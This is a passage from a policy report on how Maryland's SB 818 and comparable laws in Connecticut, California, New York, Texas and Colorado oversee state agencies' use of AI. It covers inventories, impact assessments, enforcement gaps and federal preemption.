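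Legislators can question DoIT at hearings and change its budget. Experience with a separate cybersecurity law suggests that this oversight can work slowly. The law requires DoIT to arrange outside security assessments of all executive-branch agencies at least every two years. The second round was due in 2024, but DoIT was still evaluating bids in early 2026, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026). The fiscal 2025 budget included $28 million for assessments, and DoIT spent $3.1 million of that on assessments.

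In its *Response to Department of Legislative Services Analysis* (2026), the Maryland Department of Information Technology mainly blamed the delay on a failed procurement. It added that the $28 million was also for other security work. Neither document mentions any penalty for the delay.

Legislators can also withhold money until a department delivers a report. They did this to obtain two reports on projects under a state software contract. DoIT delivered the first on time, but in February 2026 legislators were still waiting for the second, which had been due on 1 December.

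Residents and journalists can also check compliance by requesting records under the Maryland Public Information Act, though an agency might withhold parts of an impact assessment, for example to protect security. DoIT encourages agencies to publish summaries of their assessments "if appropriate" but does not require it.

### What DoIT has told legislators

DoIT officials told a Senate committee on 12 February 2026 that they had published the AI policy, set up the intake process and released the state's first AI inventory. They also presented new tools, an internship program, and a partnership with Anthropic and the Rockefeller Foundation to speed up benefits and housing permits. Their plans included "maturing AI governance capabilities" and automating some governance work. Their slides did not mention impact assessments, although the first deadline was less than 11 months away.

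In a written statement for the committee's hearing, Donna S. Edwards of the Maryland State and DC AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, argued that AI could make jobs safer and improve public services if workers had a say in how employers used it. Edwards called for employers to bargain with unions over AI's effects on duties, performance reviews and staffing. Edwards also said workers should know what data their employers collect and be able to choose whether to take part, and wanted state agencies to set an example by consulting unions before they adopt AI.

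An AI tool that rates state employees could well be rights-impacting, because it could affect equal opportunities at work, and the agency would then have to assess it. But neither the act nor the Department of Information Technology's policy gives employees or unions a role in the assessment. Employees would often be the first to notice a tool's mistakes, so leaving them out could make assessments less accurate and less fair.

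The budget analysis from the same month also contains no count of impact assessments. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services reported that agencies were still submitting findings from the studies in the state's AI roadmap, and that the Governor's Office would decide how to use them. It found $2.1 million for "AI innovation" in the proposed budget for fiscal 2027, which began in July 2026, but identified no money for reviewing assessments.

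At the end of 2025, DoIT had 34 vacant positions, including 21 it had never filled. Sixteen of those 21 were in the program that includes the AI unit, but none of the listed job titles mentions AI, so the vacancies do not show that the unit is short of people. The proposed budget would replace outside contractors in that program with ten state contract employees, who would work for the AI unit and a digital services unit. In 2024, analysts had instead expected DoIT to rely mainly on consultants for its work under the act.

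The analysts recommended that the budget committees request a report on AI from DoIT by 1 November 2026, and DoIT agreed in March. DoIT does not appear to have published the report, and the committees may not have adopted the request. Even a full report might reveal little about compliance, because the proposed request covers DoIT's efforts to implement AI, its priorities and the findings of the roadmap studies, but not the number of high-risk systems that agencies have assessed.

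### Developments in 2026

Legislators introduced more than two dozen AI bills in the session that ended on 13 April 2026. Chambers gives an incomplete list of the main measures that passed, and none of those listed changes the deadlines for impact assessments or adds a penalty. The most relevant is SB 597, which creates an AI partnership within the University System of Maryland, including a lab to help state agencies. Legislators sent it to Moore for signature.

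DoIT opened the AI Innovation Lab on 28 May, according to SamSearch's *Maryland Launches AI Innovation Lab to Enhance Government Services* (2026). WGMD's *Governor Moore Launches New AI Innovation Lab to Upscale AI Adoption* describes it as a secure place for agencies to test and develop AI tools, with training and support. The lab could help agencies find faults before the public encounters them. But the deployment rule makes no exception for tools tested there, so an agency must still complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-risk tool.

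## How other US state laws handle government use of AI

Several states have passed laws to find out where their agencies use AI. Vermont was the first of these, ordering an inventory of automated decision systems across state government in 2022. Connecticut and California followed in 2023, New York a few months after Maryland in 2024, and Texas in 2025.

The broadest of these laws is Connecticut's SB 1103, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), which covers every AI system that a state agency uses. A later bill, SB 5, amended it, according to the law firm Orrick. New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government) is the least stable. Legislators have revised it three times since Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history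 by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank.

The table compares Maryland's act with the laws of three states that have published results. The Connecticut column describes the 2023 text.

| | Maryland, SB 818 | Connecticut, SB 1103 | California, AB 302 | New York, LOADinG Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that count | High-risk AI | All AI in use | High-risk automated decision systems, in use or proposed | AI that may "directly impact the public" |
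| Who lists them | Agencies report to DoIT | Department of Administrative Services | Department of Technology, which surveys agencies | Agencies report to the Office of Information Technology Services |
| What the state publishes | Statewide inventory | Inventory with four facts about each system | Annual report to legislators | Inventory, plus each agency's list of automated employment tools |
| Impact assessment | Before deployment for new high-risk systems; later deadlines for others | Before use, for every system | Not required | Not in the statute, after two repeals |
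| What people are owed | Notice and opt-out guidance after a finding of harm | No individual rights | No individual rights | Job protections for public employees |
| Enforcement | DoIT can refuse new systems; no penalties | Ban on starting to use an unassessed system; no penalties | No penalties | No penalties for an incomplete inventory; unions can contest breaches of job protections |
| Latest published result | 132 entries without risk levels | 28 systems, one marked as decision-making | Six high-risk systems in use | 19 systems at 13 agencies |

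Each state counted something different, so the counts in the last row are not a ranking. Connecticut's 28 systems include Microsoft Teams, which California would not have counted.

### How a definition can leave a system out

Suppose software ranks applicants for public housing and a caseworker makes the final choice. In Maryland, the software is probably rights-impacting. New York State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Inventory* (2025), a codified section of state law, would also cover the software if it could "meaningfully influence" the outcome. But New York excludes "basic automation", so an agency could leave the software off its inventory if the software only applied fixed rules.

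Texas gives more weight to what the caseworker does. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* has a stricter category for "heightened scrutiny" systems. One of its key terms is "principal basis", which means that an agency uses an output to make a decision without human review or without "meaningful consideration by a human". The software would fall outside that definition if a caseworker weighed its ranking against other evidence, but not if the caseworker approved every recommendation unread. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply from a central office, because it depends on how carefully staff work day to day.

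Texas agencies must list all their AI systems, including heightened scrutiny systems, and the state's Department of Information Resources collects the lists. Local governments in Texas must review their heightened scrutiny systems too and provide the review on request. Maryland's act does not cover local governments.

California's definition has more conditions than any of the others. An automated decision system must issue "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces a person's discretionary decision and materially affects people. To be high-risk, it must also be used for decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", including those about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. An official who decides that a system fails any one of these conditions can leave it out.

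### How California went from none to six

In January 2025, California reported that it had no high-risk automated decision systems. Of the 204 agencies surveyed, 198 replied, and none of them declared one (California Department of Technology, *High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025).

The answer was hard to believe because California's corrections department had used COMPAS, software that scores people in prison, for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The state's employment department had also used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020.

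Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who study technology and civil rights, asked for the data behind the report. They write in *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026) that they received one spreadsheet, with "no" beside each agency in a column headed "Is ADS used". They found no sign that the technology department had questioned any of the answers.

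The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026 and listed six systems in use:

- COMPAS, which helps to plan prisoners' rehabilitation
- a tool that predicts whether a person will be arrested for a felony after release
- a system that recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole
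- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in online exams
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays
- software that looks for fraud in unemployment claims.

The legal definition was the same for both reports, but the department told legislators that its staff had met with agencies and questioned them for the second report.

Even so, the department held those interviews only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, so it could use them to find systems that didn't belong on the list, but not systems that agencies had failed to report. Six agencies withdrew seven systems. Some of the withdrawals look right, such as those of a cybersecurity tool and a system whose automated features were switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is less clearly right. The agency said the system only compiled data, but the name suggests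 that it does more.

The technology department also read the law narrowly in places. It told legislators that the statute covers only the six areas it lists, not others such as tax. But the statute introduces those areas with "including", which normally signals examples rather than a complete list, and the department itself accepted a system in a seventh area, unemployment insurance.

Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that are still missing. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the health risks of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program. The 2026 report gives the public useful details, such as who can appeal a score and to whom, so Copeland and Glaberson go too far when they argue that inventories are the wrong tool altogether. They object that keeping an inventory means accepting that agencies will use such systems and building a bureaucracy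 around them. They are right, though, that California relies on agencies to report their own systems and that an agency faces no consequences if it doesn't.

### New York's short list and its auditors

New York published its first AI inventory on 30 December 2025. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reported that the inventory lists 19 programs from only 13 of about 100 agencies. It includes Google Translate and companion robots for older people, but omits the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used to detect fraud since 2010. The State Police do not appear at all, although they use Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring service that another agency did report.

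The head of the Office of Information Technology Services, Dru Rai, told legislators in February 2026 that the list was probably "smaller than it should be". He thought agencies might have withheld systems for safety or privacy reasons, which the law allows. The office also said in a disclaimer that it had not independently validated the entries. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies may also disagree about what affects the public. One agency might regard software that sorts permit applications as an internal tool, while another might report it.

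In April 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, an elected official who audits state agencies, published a review of their AI governance. Agencies were using AI for purposes ranging from prison surveillance to elder care without a clear framework for oversight, according to FingerLakes1's *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025). The auditors called training "non-existent" and predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses. The information technology office revised its policy before the audit came out, but the inventory still missed some uses.

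Audits do not guarantee quick fixes either. DiNapoli criticized New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI in 2023. Three years later, the city had only partially carried out the recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

Maryland has one advantage over both states, because DoIT learns about many new systems through its intake process without waiting for an annual survey. For software as old as COMPAS or New York's facial recognition, however, DoIT depends on agencies' own reports, much as California does.

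### Assessment before use

Connecticut has the strictest rule on timing. Since 1 February 2024, an agency there may not start using any AI system until it has assessed whether the system would cause unlawful discrimination. If the agency head decides that it would, the agency may not use the system. The Department of Administrative Services must keep checking systems in use. Maryland's legislators dropped a similar clause from their first draft.

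Connecticut's AI inventory page lists "yes" under "Impact Assessed" for all 28 systems, including Grammarly and an engine that scores students' written answers. The state does not publish the assessments there, so readers cannot tell whether the scoring engine received more scrutiny than Grammarly.

The answers in the decision-making column are harder to accept. The law requires disclosure of whether a system is used to "independently make, inform or materially support" a decision. Only CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity product, has a "yes". The scoring engine has a "no", although it at least informs a judgment, because teachers can accept or override its marks. A product that the state treasurer's office uses to look for fraud in claims also has a "no". Officials may have considered only whether the software acts alone.

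New York once had a stronger rule than Connecticut's. New York State's *Impact assessments*, a section of the 2024 law, required an agency that found biased outcomes to stop using the system and any information it had produced. The section took effect on 1 July 2025 and expired the same day, because legislators had already voted to repeal it. Hochul signed a second law with new assessment requirements in December 2025, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) removed those two months later, so the requirements never bound any agency.

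### What workers and the public receive

New York has kept its protections for public employees through every revision of its law. An agency may not use AI in a way that causes employees to lose their positions, hours or wages, and it may not transfer their existing duties to an AI system. The 2026 amendment extended these limits to counties, cities, towns and villages. The limits expire on 1 July 2028.

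The Manhattan Institute argues that the ban on transferring duties blocks the most useful applications of AI even when no employee loses a job or pay. Software saves the most time on routine work such as sorting claims, which employees already do. The ban may be narrower than it looks because it covers only AI that may directly affect the public, but no court has interpreted it. Unions consider the ban a reasonable condition for adopting AI. SB 818 gives Maryland's employees no comparable protection.

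These laws do less for the people affected by government decisions. In California, someone with the highest score on the tool that predicts felony arrests cannot join the state's community reentry programs. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who wants to contest one must go to the county that supplied the criminal record. AB 302 led to the disclosure of this arrangement but provides no better way to contest a score. A 2026 bill, SB 1248, would have barred state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated system, but it died in the appropriations process.

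Colorado's SB 24-205, a 2024 law, gave individuals more protection than Maryland's act. It covered both private companies and public bodies, and it let people correct their data and appeal a decision. Organizations using high-risk AI also had to assess it and publish disclosures. Legislators later moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

The state then had to estimate the cost of its own compliance. The updated request for the 2026–27 budget was $4.1 million and about 18 full-time positions, according to *Staff Figure Setting FY 2026-27* (McLeer, 2026), an analysis for the legislature's budget committee. In March, McLeer advised the committee to refuse the request. Legislators had asked the Office of Information Technology for a list of the systems it believed the law covered, but the office had not supplied one. The office expected to spend an average of 7.5 hours reviewing each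 system. McLeer calculated that, under the original staffing plan, agencies would spend another 91 hours on each system, even though most systems would probably not be high-risk.

Much of the disagreement was about definitions. The executive branch read "artificial intelligence system" broadly enough to include older software, while the bill's sponsors thought the duties were much lighter. The gap was widest at the Judicial Department, which asked for $76,329 after the technology office had estimated the department's costs at almost $1.3 million. Maryland's 2024 cost estimate was uncertain for a similar reason.

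Texas's Department of Information Resources is also asking for about $7.1 million for AI work in fiscal years 2028 and 2029, according to GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI*. The money would pay for training and test programs as well as governance, so it would cover more than the cost of SB 1964.

### Flexible rules or fixed duties

Maryland's legislators left most of the detail to DoIT, and California's experience supports that choice. California's definition dates from 2023 and depends on "simplified output", a term that fits a risk score better than a chatbot. The 2026 report omits Poppy, an assistant for state employees that runs on models such as Claude. If a caseworker asks such a tool to summarize a file and it leaves out a medical condition, the applicant could be harmed as much as by a bad risk score. DoIT can add that use to its policy without a new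 law, whereas California's legislators might have to amend the statute.

Colorado's experience also supports flexibility. Two years after the state's law passed, legislators were still seeking a meeting with the attorney general to learn how the office interpreted the law's main terms. A department with clear authority to define those terms could have settled their meaning sooner.

The drawback of flexibility is that officials can loosen a rule as easily as they tighten it. In June 2026, New York's information technology office revised its AI policy, dropping a requirement that certain agencies, including the Labor Department, carry out risk assessments with the office. Zou notes that the Labor Department uses a job-matching product from Eightfold, a company facing a lawsuit over its screening practices. The change did not require a legislative vote, and DoIT could make a similar change to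 its own policy.

Texas takes a middle course by requiring formal rules. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, the state's Department of Information Resources must set a code of ethics for AI "by rule", in line with the federal AI Risk Management Framework. Rules take longer to write than a policy but are harder to change unnoticed.

Fixed duties have the opposite strengths. Anyone can read Connecticut's law and know that an agency had to assess a system before switching it on. But staff must also assess harmless software such as Grammarly, which leaves them less time to assess the engine that grades students. Legislatures can repeal statutes, as New York has done twice, but a repeal requires a bill and a recorded vote.

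The stronger case is for setting in law the requirements that let outsiders check the work, and leaving technical decisions to DoIT. DoIT is better placed than legislators to choose a bias test or decide how to treat a new kind of chatbot. It has less need for discretion over whether to publish risk levels, what an assessment must contain at a minimum, or whether someone questions an agency that reports no high-risk AI. Maryland's act does not require anyone to ask such questions, but California's list of high-risk AI grew from none to six under an unchanged definition once officials asked more of them.

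### Whether federal law could override Maryland's act

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 sought to curb state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" laws, and asked for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state rules. Under the order, the proposal was not to override state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI", a description that fits SB 818 well.

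The exception applies only to the proposal to Congress, not to the lawsuits or funding conditions. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The campaign is also aimed at burdens on AI companies, so a law about how Maryland runs its own agencies is an unlikely target. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI laws.

If Congress did pass a law preempting state AI laws, it would be hard to apply to SB 818 directly. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private actors, and that Congress cannot order a state not to legislate. A federal ban on Maryland's instructions to its own agencies would therefore be hard to defend. Congress could instead attach conditions to federal grants or limit what any buyer may demand from an AI vendor. Such a limit might make it harder for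 Maryland's agencies to get the technical documents they need for an impact assessment.
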